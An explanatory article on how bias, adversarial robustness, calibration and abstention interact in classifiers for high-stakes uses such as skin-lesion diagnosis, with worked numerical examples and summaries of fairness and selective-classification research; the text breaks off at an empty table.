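# Bias, Robustness and Uncertainty of Machine-Learning Models in Human-Critical Settings

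## What bias, robustness, uncertainty and deferral mean

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to make predictions. A bank can train one on past borrowers' records to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Hospitals use such models to read medical images, and some courts and probation services use them to estimate who will reoffend. The models often work better for some people than for others. For one group, a model's predictions may be less accurate, more likely to change when the input changes slightly, or given with less reliable confidence estimates. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, as fairness, robustness and uncertainty quantification, but in practice they affect one another. For example, a hospital may want its model to hand doubtful cases to a doctor. This safeguard works only if, in every group of patients, the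 model reports low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong.

A human-critical setting is a use in which a wrong decision can cause a person to lose their health, liberty or livelihood. The EU's AI Act has a similar category, called high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes credit scoring (but not detecting financial fraud), pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. The list also includes law enforcement, recruitment and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and a separate list of products covers medical devices. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their start to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028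 for products such as medical devices.

This section uses one invented example to define all its terms. A hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to predict from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign. Of the 10,000 training images, 300 show dark skin. A group is a set of people or cases that share an attribute, here skin tone.

### Where dataset bias comes from

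Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples. When 97% of the images come from lighter-skinned patients, errors on the rest have little effect on that average. Cutting the error on darker skin from 40% to 20% would lower the average by 0.6 percentage points, while cutting the error on lighter skin by just one point would lower it by 0.97. A simple classifier that can't fit both groups well will therefore use features that work on lighter skin, such as a brown patch that stands out from its surroundings. A large neural network can often fit every training image, but it can still make errors on new patients because a great many rules fit 300 images, and most of those rules are wrong.

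More images do not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose the doctors who labelled the images missed a quarter of the melanomas on dark skin and recorded them as benign. A classifier that reproduces its training labels perfectly will miss them too, and testing it on images labelled by the same doctors will not reveal the error. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, simulated this error in eleven combinations of medical dataset and group. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, and tested them all on clean labels.

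The damage depended on how easily a model could tell the groups apart from the image alone. Jones and Glocker measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For a patient's sex it was 0.64 on photographs of the retina and 0.98 or more on chest X-rays. Below 0.9 they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy; as the groups became easier to separate, the mislabelled group lost more. An identity from probability theory explains why:

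p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

Here x is the image, y the label and a the group. If the model can identify the group from the image, it can learn a separate rule for each group, including the wrong rule for the mislabelled one. If it cannot, it learns one rule for all groups, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Skin type in dermatology photographs scored 0.891, just within the harmless range, though with ten models per condition a small drop in performance could have gone undetected.

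Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn a spurious correlation, which is a link in the training data between a feature and the label that does not hold for everyone. Suppose the hospital's cancer clinic lays a ruler beside each suspicious lesion before photographing it, and most of the clinic's patients have light skin. The classifier can do well by treating rulers as a sign of cancer. Darker-skinned patients come mainly through a general practice that uses no rulers, so the classifier misses their melanomas. The classifier can also use skin tone as a shortcut if nearly all the training images of dark skin happen to show benign lesions. Developers can collect data that break such a link, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, but only if they have anticipated it.

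Jones and Glocker classify bias by its causal route. Groups may differ in how often they have the disease, how annotators label it, or how it looks. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) illustrates the last with a group whose patients are diagnosed later, so that the same condition appears more severe on the image. The classification matters because one dataset can fit opposing causal explanations. A low rate of melanoma among a hospital's darker-skinned patients might reflect biology, in which case the classifier should use that fact, or missed referrals, in which case it should not. Someone who knows the clinics has to judge which explanation is right, because the images alone can't show it.

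Real skin-lesion classifiers perform differently across skin tones, but the cause is disputed. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reviewed 18 studies, six of which reported results by skin tone, and found an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, think unfamiliar diseases matter more. Their cancer-trained model's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) fell from 0.62 to 0.21 when they tested it on mostly non-cancerous conditions. On matched diagnoses, the difference between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models and had no consistent direction; the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin. The comparison is uneven because the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group and the tasks had different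 numbers of classes. Still, the cancer model's internal features barely grouped images of the same unfamiliar condition together, which suggests that the lack of those diseases in its training data did hurt its performance. Much of the older literature cannot settle the question because, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, studies rarely report diagnostic failures by skin type, and the effect of pigmentation is hard to separate from those of lesion mix, body site and imaging method.

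### Measuring the gap between groups

The hospital now tests its classifier on 1,000 new lesions for which it has biopsy results.

| Result | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, predicted malignant | 144 | 24 |
| Malignant, predicted benign | 16 | 16 |
| Benign, predicted malignant | 64 | 28 |
| Benign, predicted benign | 576 | 132 |
| All lesions | 800 | 200 |

Accuracy is 90% on lighter skin and 78% on darker skin. Darker-skinned patients are therefore the worst group, meaning the group on which a model is least accurate when it decides every case. This gap is barely visible in the overall accuracy of 87.6%.

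Fairness measures compare more specific rates. Write Y = 1 for a malignant lesion, Ŷ = 1 for a prediction of malignancy, and A = 0 or 1 for the two groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The classifier passes. It predicts malignancy for 208 of 800 lighter-skinned patients and 52 of 200 darker-skinned ones, 26% in both cases, so the demographic parity difference is zero. Equal opportunity looks only at people who really are positive:

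P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here the classifier fails badly. It finds 144 of 160 cancers on lighter skin (90%) and 24 of 40 on darker skin (60%), an equal opportunity difference of 30 percentage points. Equalized odds is stricter still and requires equality among the benign cases as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false alarm rates are 10% and 17.5%, so the classifier fails on this count too.

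In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the last two measures because they found demographic parity seriously flawed. It allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as in the table, and they expected this to happen where a group has little training data. It can also rule out a perfect classifier. If 20% of lesions were malignant in one group and 5% in the other, a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds. However, demographic parity needs no true labels, whereas equal opportunity would be calculated from the wrong labels if doctors had recorded melanomas as benign.

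None of these measures can identify a cause, because they depend only on counts of cases by group, outcome and prediction. Hardt and colleagues proved that different underlying structures can produce identical counts, so either the ruler or the shortage of images could explain the table above.

A problem can show up in one rate but not in another. In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), skin-cancer classifiers kept an overall accuracy of about 0.72 on a new test set, close to their original result, but their precision (the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct) was significantly lower on darker skin. The size of a gap also depends on how people are grouped. When *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) used six skin-tone categories instead of three, the gap in the share of true cases found grew by 7.7 to 10.5 percentage points in three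 networks. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a broad group's rate is an average of the rates inside it, so splitting groups can only widen the largest gap or leave it unchanged. Small groups also add noise.

### Deliberate changes and natural shifts

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs or training data change. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. The attacker starts from an ordinary image xᵢ with true label yᵢ and searches nearby for the version on which the model does worst. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes the search as

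x† = argmax L(θ; x, yᵢ), over all x within distance ε of xᵢ

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and ε for the largest change allowed, often too small for a person to see. A clinic that earns money from removing lesions could shift the pixels of a harmless mole by a shade or two until the classifier reads "malignant".

Adversarial training is the main defence. At each training step, the developer computes the small change to each image that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the changed images. This increases adversarial robustness, which means robustness to deliberate changes.

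Two quantities describe how secure a single prediction is. The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input image that changes the model's prediction. The margin is the confidence the model outputs for its prediction, with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. If a classifier calls a melanoma malignant with confidence 0.9, the margin is +0.9. If it calls the melanoma benign with confidence 0.7, the margin is −0.7.

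Most changes to a model's inputs happen without an attacker, as when a hospital buys a new camera or a rural practice starts sending phone pictures of eczema. In Tjiu and Lu's review, the AUROC was 0.90 in specialist settings, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphones, but the settings differed in patients and lesions as well as cameras. According to the National Academies' report, simple pixel changes often cannot describe such natural shifts. A classifier that withstands an attacker may therefore still fail in a new clinic.

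### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Classifiers usually produce a probability before they produce a label. If the hospital's classifier gives a lesion probability p of being malignant, entropy turns that number into a measure of doubt:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. It is about 0.72 bits when p is 0.8 or 0.2, and about 0.19 bits when p is 0.97.

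*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the common ways to get such a probability from a neural network. The network outputs one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence. This needs no extra computation, but it tends to be overconfident on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and its confidence is the largest of their averaged probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by repeating the prediction many times, with different random units switched off each time, and averaging the results. Some methods also use the spread of the predictions, because an average can hide disagreement. For example, five networks that output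 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 have the same mean as five that all output 0.6.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a classifier gives 1,000 lesions a 0.9 probability of being malignant and 900 of them are, it is well calibrated at that value. But suppose 900 of the lesions were on lighter skin, with 828 malignant, and 100 were on darker skin, with 72 malignant. The observed frequency is then 92% for lighter skin and 72% for darker skin, so the classifier lacks within-group calibration, which requires the agreement to hold in each group.

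Temperature scaling, the usual fix, does not correct this problem. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before the softmax. In a two-class task, this moves every 0.9 to the same new value, so the same score still means different things for the two groups. Calibration can also deteriorate once a model is in use, and the National Academies' report recommends calibrating to the conditions after deployment. This is easy for a self-driving car, whose sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went, but a hospital has to wait for biopsy results and may never biopsy the lesions it believes are benign.

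A classifier can be calibrated within each group and still be unfair by the measures above. Suppose 20% of darker-skinned patients' lesions are malignant, and a model gives every one of these patients a probability of 0.2. The model is perfectly calibrated for that group, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it finds none of their cancers. Hardt and colleagues cite a general result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy equalized odds.

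A model's uncertainty can come from the data or from the model's limited knowledge, and the two call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If a photograph is so blurred that half of all lesions with that appearance are malignant, more blurred photographs will not change those odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. A classifier may be uncertain about a sharp picture of a melanoma on a dark-skinned patient's foot only because its training set held two such images, and two hundred more would help. Epistemic uncertainty particularly affects groups with little data. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (2024) uses Goodman and Flaxman's term "uncertainty bias" for the result in lending, where a cautious algorithm approves fewer loans to minorities on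 whom it has few records.

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible answers. A conformal prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, called its conformal coverage. The set for one lesion might be "melanoma" alone, and the set for a harder one "melanoma, mole or wart". The basic guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so coverage can differ between groups. With a target of 90%, the sets could contain the true label for 740 of 800 lighter-skinned patients (92.5%) but only 160 of 200 darker-skinned patients (80%).

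### Abstention, deferral and what the human sees

Abstention, also called selective classification or selective prediction, means that the model gives no prediction when its confidence is below a threshold. A classical rule, which Rabanser traces to Chow in 1957, sets the threshold from the penalties for errors and abstentions. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention, the model should predict whenever its probability of being wrong is at most c. At c = 0.1, it should predict only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The rule treats all errors alike, so it is poorly suited to a cancer clinic, where a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

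Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Suppose that with the hospital's threshold, the classifier decides 700 of the 800 lighter-skin lesions and gets 665 right, and decides 120 of the 200 darker-skin lesions and gets 96 right. Its accuracy rises from 87.6% on all lesions to 92.8% on the ones it decides. Coverage is 87.5% for lighter-skin lesions and 60% for darker-skin lesions, and selective accuracy is 95% and 80% respectively. Accuracy has improved for both groups, but the gap between them has grown from 12 to 15 percentage points.

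Deferral means passing a case to a human who decides it. In the simplest arrangement, the human receives every case the model abstains on. In learning to defer, the rule for passing cases is trained. The benefit depends on how well the human does on the cases passed. The classifier would have been right on 60 of the 80 darker-skin lesions it abstained on, so deferring to a doctor who gets fewer than 60 right makes the results worse. A dermatologist can at least order a biopsy, but Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unequal Uncertainty* that in lending and in predicting reoffending, the outcome lies in the future and the human has no better access to it than the model.

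The hospital must also decide what the doctor sees. Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs. In selective abstention, the system withholds any prediction whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and the doctor judges unaided. In selective friction, the doctor always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. With a threshold of about 0.72 bits, either design would apply to lesions with a predicted probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Hiding the prediction protects the doctor from a poor suggestion but discards its information. If the classifier is unsure about dark skin more often, doctors will also judge darker-skinned patients unaided more often. A flag preserves the information, but people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and they find statements of uncertainty hard to interpret. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds and leave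 open whether it improves decisions.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether the hospital should let its classifier hand over doubtful cases is really several questions, and no single kind of study answers them all.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Under which conditions must a gap in accuracy become a gap in robustness or abstention? | Whether real classifiers meet the conditions |
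| Tests on stored data | For which patients does this classifier err, waver or abstain? | What doctors would do with its output |
| Simulations | How would each group fare if a human of assumed skill took the deferred cases? | Whether real doctors have that skill |
| Experiments with human decision-makers | Do people decide better when a prediction is visible, hidden or flagged? | Whether the effect survives routine work and real stakes |
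| Clinical evidence | Does the system hold up in new hospitals, and does care change? | Often, which part of the system made the difference |
| Legal analysis and audits | When does unequal abstention amount to discrimination, and do systems in use show it? | Which design gives patients the best outcome |

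## Mathematical results: how margins link a group's accuracy, robustness and abstention

### Chow's rule and unequal calibration

Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when q, the probability that its prediction is wrong, is greater than c, the loss from abstaining when an error has a loss of 1. This rule minimizes the average loss because predicting has an expected loss of q, and the rule chooses the option with the smaller expected loss in each case. With c = 0.2, the hospital's classifier should call a lesion malignant if the probability of malignancy is at least 0.8, call it benign if that probability is at most 0.2, and otherwise abstain.

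Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. The model misclassifies cases at the threshold with probability c, so lowering c slightly, until the model abstains on another 1% of cases, removes errors equal to c × 1% of all cases. In principle, a hospital could add up these steps to estimate its error rate without doing any biopsies.

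All of this assumes that q is the true probability of an error, but the hospital has only the model's confidence score. If abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2 and the model's confidence is 85%, the estimated risk of error is 0.15, so the rule keeps the prediction. But if the model is right for only 70% of the darker-skinned patients with that score, each of these predictions has an expected loss of 0.30, more than the 0.20 for abstaining. The rule can also abstain too often. If the model's confidence for a group is 75% but it is right 90% of the time, the rule hands over cases at a loss of 0.20 when keeping the predictions would have an expected loss of only 0.10. Checking calibration on all patients together can miss both problems, as the earlier example with scores of 0.9 showed.

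Chow's rule needs slightly less than calibration within each group. It only needs the stated and true risk to lie on the same side of c in every group. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, the rule keeps a prediction whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But a score that has to work for any value of c must be calibrated within each group.

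A single correction for everybody, such as temperature scaling, helps little. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that such corrections rarely change how the model ranks its cases, and this ranking determines which cases it abstains on first. They compare real classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on all its wrong predictions before any right one. The ideal classifier makes no errors on the cases it decides, as long as its coverage is no higher than its accuracy on all cases. The hospital's classifier was right on 78% of darker-skin lesions and decided 60% of them, so ideal ordering would have raised its selective accuracy from 80% to 100%. For lighter skin, the gain would have been only 5 points, from 95% to 100%. Better ordering could not close these gaps completely, since some malignant and benign lesions look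 the same in a photograph.

### When abstention raises or lowers a group's accuracy

What happens to a group for which the model is badly calibrated? Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, answered this for a broad family of cases by looking at how a group's margins are distributed. They first rescale the confidence p of a two-class model so that a coin toss counts as zero:

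κ = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

Rescaling turns a confidence of 50% into κ = 0, 73% into 0.5, 88% into 1 and 98% into 2. It keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not affect which ones the model abstains on. The margin is +κ if the prediction is right and −κ if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ.

Let F(m) be the share of a group's margins that are at or below m. The model then decides a share F(−τ) of the group's cases wrongly and a share 1 − F(τ) correctly, so its selective accuracy on the group is

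S(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean μ and have a density f. Such a distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of F is a concave function on all values up to μ. The theorem has two parts:

- Suppose F is left-log-concave. If S(0), the accuracy without abstention, is at least ½, then S(τ) never falls as τ rises. If S(0) is below ½, S(τ) never rises.
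- Conversely, suppose S(τ) never falls for any shifted copy of F whose accuracy without abstention is at least ½. Then F is left-log-concave.

A group's margin distribution is left-log-concave if, when we count its cases from the most confident errors upwards, each new slice of margins increases the count by a smaller percentage than the last, up to the mean margin. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread.

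When a group's margins have a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the abstention threshold τ can lower accuracy on the remaining predictions. For example, if the margins follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred on 1, accuracy rises from 78.9% without abstention to 84.5% at τ = 1, then falls to 68.2% at τ = 5 and 59.8% at τ = 10. It falls because wrong predictions are nearly as common as right ones among extremely confident predictions.

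The proof looks at what the model gives up when the threshold rises slightly. Relative to the size of the rise, it gives up a fraction f(−τ)/F(−τ) of its remaining wrong predictions and a fraction f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)) of its remaining right ones. Accuracy rises when the first fraction is larger. By symmetry,

f(τ) / (1 − F(τ)) = f(2μ − τ) / F(2μ − τ)

so both fractions are values of the same ratio, f/F, taken at −τ and at 2μ − τ. If the group's accuracy is at least ½, then μ is at least 0 and −τ is the point further left. Left-log-concavity means that f/F shrinks from left to right up to the mean, so the model loses a larger fraction of its wrong predictions.

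The argument so far does not cover τ < μ, because 2μ − τ then lies above the mean. But at most half the margins are then below τ, so f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)) is no larger than f(τ)/F(τ), which is no larger than f(−τ)/F(−τ). If μ is negative, the order of the two points reverses, and the same argument shows that accuracy falls.

The symmetry assumption is restrictive, and Jones and colleagues could relax it in only one direction. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it still rises when the distribution is skewed towards confident correct predictions. They have no such result for a group with accuracy above 50% but a long tail of confident errors, and the worst groups in two of their five datasets looked like this.

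### A worked example with three groups

Suppose the margins of three groups are normally distributed with means of 2, 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1, which is when its stated confidence is below 88%.

| | Group A (mean 2) | Group B (mean 0.5) | Group C (mean −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model decides every case | 97.7% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
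| Accuracy after every margin falls by 0.5 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Selective accuracy with abstention | 99.8% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Coverage with abstention | 84% | 38% | 38% |

The second row describes a loss of robustness, for example from an attack or a worse camera. Group A loses 4 percentage points and group B loses 19, because many more of B's correct predictions have margins just above zero. B's margins cluster around zero, which also explains its low coverage. Group C loses 15 points, fewer than B, but only because it had fewer correct predictions to lose. It loses about half of them, compared with 28% for B.

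Abstention helps groups A and B and harms group C, as the theorem predicts. When the model is confident about a case in group C, it is usually wrong. A group can be in this position from the start if a spurious correlation misleads the model, as with melanomas photographed without a ruler. It can also reach this position later if its margins fall. If a change lowers all of group B's margins by 0.5, their mean is zero and selective accuracy is exactly 50% at every threshold, so abstention no longer helps. If the margins fall by 1 instead, group B becomes group C, and abstaining lowers accuracy on the remaining cases.

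Whether a hospital would conclude that abstention makes the model fairer to group B depends on the measure it reports. Abstention narrows the accuracy gap between A and B from 28.6 to 17.6 points, but it raises the ratio of B's error rate to A's from 13.6 to 111. The threshold removes 94% of A's errors and only 78% of B's. It also removes 55% of B's correct predictions, compared with 14% of A's.

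Jones and colleagues suggest comparing the model with a baseline that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions, but chooses at random which right ones and which wrong ones to keep, ignoring group. Nobody could use this baseline in practice, because it requires knowing the true labels. If groups A and B are equally large, it gives accuracies of 99.3% and 88.2%. The real model reaches only 82.2% on group B, so its abstentions favour group A even though the accuracy gap narrows. Jones and colleagues proved that the worse group's accuracy can never exceed the baseline when the two groups' margin distributions are log-concave (as normal distributions are) and differ only in their position.

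The groups' spreads matter as well as their means. If a fourth group had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the model would be right on 97.7% of its cases, just as for group A. But lowering every margin by 0.5 would reduce the group's accuracy to 50%, and abstention would reduce its coverage to 2%. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with a drawing of two groups of points that a line classifies perfectly. An attacker with a fixed budget could flip the classification of 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a different line, also perfectly accurate, the attacker could flip 30% of each. Equal accuracy therefore does not guarantee equal robustness, and it is sometimes possible to make robustness more equal while keeping accuracy equal.

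### What within-group calibration would change

The example also shows how far a single threshold can be from Chow's rule. With normal margins of standard deviation 1 and mean μ, a prediction with rescaled confidence κ is right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2μκ))

whereas the model states 1 / (1 + e^(−2κ)). The two agree only if μ is 1. At the threshold of κ = 1, where the model states 88%, it is actually right 98% of the time in group A and 73% of the time in group B.

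If the loss from abstaining is 0.12, a model using these true probabilities would have a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B. Selective accuracy would then be 99.3% for A and 91.5% for B. The gap would shrink to 7.8 points, and the ratio of error rates would be 12.9, slightly lower than without abstention. But coverage would be 94% for group A and only 7% for group B. Calibrating within groups protects B's patients from bad predictions by sending nearly all of them to a human, so their outcomes depend almost entirely on that human's decisions.

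Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that if a two-class score is calibrated within each group, no group's selective accuracy falls as the threshold rises. This rules out the harm seen in group C. Raising the threshold drops the cases the model is least likely to have got right among those it still decides, so it can't lower the average. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) has a matching result for models that predict a number, such as blood pressure.

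The method of Bu and colleagues trains the model towards sufficiency, which means that once the model's internal features are known, the group provides no further information about the label. A given score then corresponds to the same probability of the label in every group. The score may still differ from that probability, but according to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), relabelling the score's values is then enough to calibrate it within each group. A single correction can therefore work for all groups, but only after training has removed the differences between them.

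### Confidence and distance to the decision boundary

So far the example has treated a loss of robustness as a fall in margins. In a linear model this is exactly right. A two-class linear model computes the log-odds z = w·x + b from the input x, with weights w, and its decision boundary is where z is 0. The distance from an input to the boundary is

d = |z| / ‖w‖ = 2κ / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Distance is therefore proportional to rescaled confidence, with the same factor for every input. If ‖w‖ is 5, an attacker who moves every input by 0.2 in the worst direction lowers every margin by 0.5, as in the second row of the table. The predictions that are easiest to flip are also the least confident ones, so abstention catches them first.

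In a deep network, the factor relating the margin to the distance from the decision boundary varies from image to image. The last layer is linear, but the earlier layers that compute its inputs stretch some regions of the input space and compress others. Suppose the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs (its logits) is 4 for one image and 2 for another. If the first gap closes at a rate of 40 per unit of change to the image and the second at a rate of 4, the distances to the boundary are 0.1 and 0.5. The network is more confident about the first image, but that image is five times closer to the boundary.

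A weaker link between confidence and distance does hold for every network. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that a change to the input can flip a prediction only if

logit gap ≤ √2 · ‖change in the logits‖

A prediction flips only if the winning class's logit falls, another class's logit rises, or both, by enough in total to close the gap between them. These two movements add up to at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. So if an input change of size ε can move the logits by at most Lε, the input's distance to the decision boundary is at least the logit gap divided by √2 · L. High confidence therefore guarantees robustness only if L is small, and Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that even then a more confident image can be closer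 to the boundary than a less confident one.

Kalita and Singh do not need to know L. Instead, they measure how much the logits of unlabelled images move under six mild changes, such as a small rotation or added noise. They then set a threshold for the logit gap so that, for at most a chosen share of all images, say 5%, the prediction passes the threshold but flips under one of these changes. This guarantee held in all 84 runs. But it is an average over all images, so if a group makes up 5% of the patients, all its predictions could pass the threshold and then flip without violating the guarantee.

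In their experiments, confidence detected errors on unaltered images better than checking whether a prediction stayed the same under the six changes. But it was worse than guessing at separating deliberately attacked images from clean ones (AUROC 0.37), because the attacked images tended to receive higher confidence. The stability check reached 0.83 on the same task. Distance to the boundary may help even without an attacker, since in *RAT* (2025) it was better than other scores at finding errors among highly confident predictions.

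Adversarial training often brings deep networks closer to the linear case. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit gap with the estimated distance to the boundary in 32 adversarially trained networks that classify small everyday photographs. The rank correlation ranged from 0.28, where the two measures agree on the order of 64% of image pairs, to 0.85, where they agree on about 92%. It was at least 0.68 in all but two networks. A network's robustness did not predict this agreement. One of the two exceptions, with a correlation of 0.43, was among the most robust networks, so developers need to test the relation on their own model before they use confidence to estimate distance.

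Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They searched for the decision boundary near each of 100 correctly classified test images and found it close by in many independent directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, and so more like the flat boundary of a linear model. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's architecture or test accuracy.

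## Tests on stored data: whose predictions are easiest to change

The last section used invented margins. With a trained model and stored cases, researchers can estimate how far each group lies from the decision boundary. They can also alter the training data and see whose predictions change.

### Distance to the boundary, group by group

Nanda and colleagues speak of robustness bias when one group's cases lie significantly closer to the decision boundary than everyone else's, or significantly farther from it. For a group P and a distance τ, they calculate

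I(P, τ) = (cases in P that the model gets right and that lie farther than τ from the boundary) / (all cases in P)

At τ = 0 this is the group's accuracy, and it falls as τ grows. The area under the resulting curve is the group's average distance to the boundary, with every wrong prediction counted as a distance of zero. Comparing this area with that for all other cases gives a single number for the group.

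This number depends on accuracy as well as robustness. The hospital's classifier is right on 90% of lighter-skin lesions and 78% of darker-skin ones. If 70% of the correct predictions in each group lie farther than τ from the boundary, I is 63% for lighter skin and about 55% for darker skin, although correct predictions are equally robust in both groups. Nanda and colleagues also define a version that counts only correct predictions, which would be 70% for both groups here. They used the area to audit neural networks, so differences in accuracy may explain part of what they found.

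The exact distance to the decision boundary can't feasibly be calculated for a deep network, so they estimated upper and lower limits. An attack gives an upper limit by searching for a small change to the image that alters the prediction. If a change of size 0.3 succeeds, the boundary is at most 0.3 away, though a better attack might find a smaller change. Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's answers. The more strongly the answers agree, the larger the radius within which the combined answer almost certainly stays the same. However, this radius applies to the smoothed model, whose boundary can differ from that of the original network.

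Nanda and colleagues checked the estimates on multinomial logistic regression, a simple model for which the distance has an exact formula. They split five image datasets by class, gender or race into 151 groups and asked whether each group was more or less robust than the rest. Each of the two attacks they tried was right for 125 groups, and randomized smoothing was right for 101. Guessing would be right for about 75, so smoothing alone is weak evidence about any single group.

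One of the datasets was UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by age, gender and race. The networks had to predict each person's age group. In every network, predictions for Black people tended to be less robust than the rest and predictions for Asian people more robust, and the attacks and smoothing showed similar trends. Predictions were also less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and more robust for children under 15. If the racial groups in the photographs differ in age, age may explain some of the difference in robustness between them.

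For some other groups, the direction of the gap depended on the network. Networks first trained on general photographs already showed some gaps after one pass through the face data. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model, so an audit of one hospital's classifier would not establish whether another classifier trained on the same images has the same bias.

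### Adversarial training favours the easier class

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data, but not equally for everyone. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

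| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Cats lost the most accuracy on unaltered images and gained the least protection. The ordinary network failed on every attacked image, so the gap between the two classes under attack started at zero. Adversarial training made the network more accurate on both classes under attack, but the gap grew to 48 percentage points. On unaltered images, the gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, while the ratio of the error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. The gap on unaltered images may therefore have widened simply because the network became less accurate overall, a possibility Xu and colleagues also raise.

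They answered it with a theoretical example in which average accuracy hardly changes. A version with one measurement shows the mechanism. Suppose the hospital's classifier uses only a score for how irregular a lesion's outline is. The scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for benign lesions, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for malignant ones. The two kinds of lesion are equally common. The classifier predicts "malignant" above a threshold, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.5.

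| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Benign errors | Malignant errors | Benign errors under attack | Malignant errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
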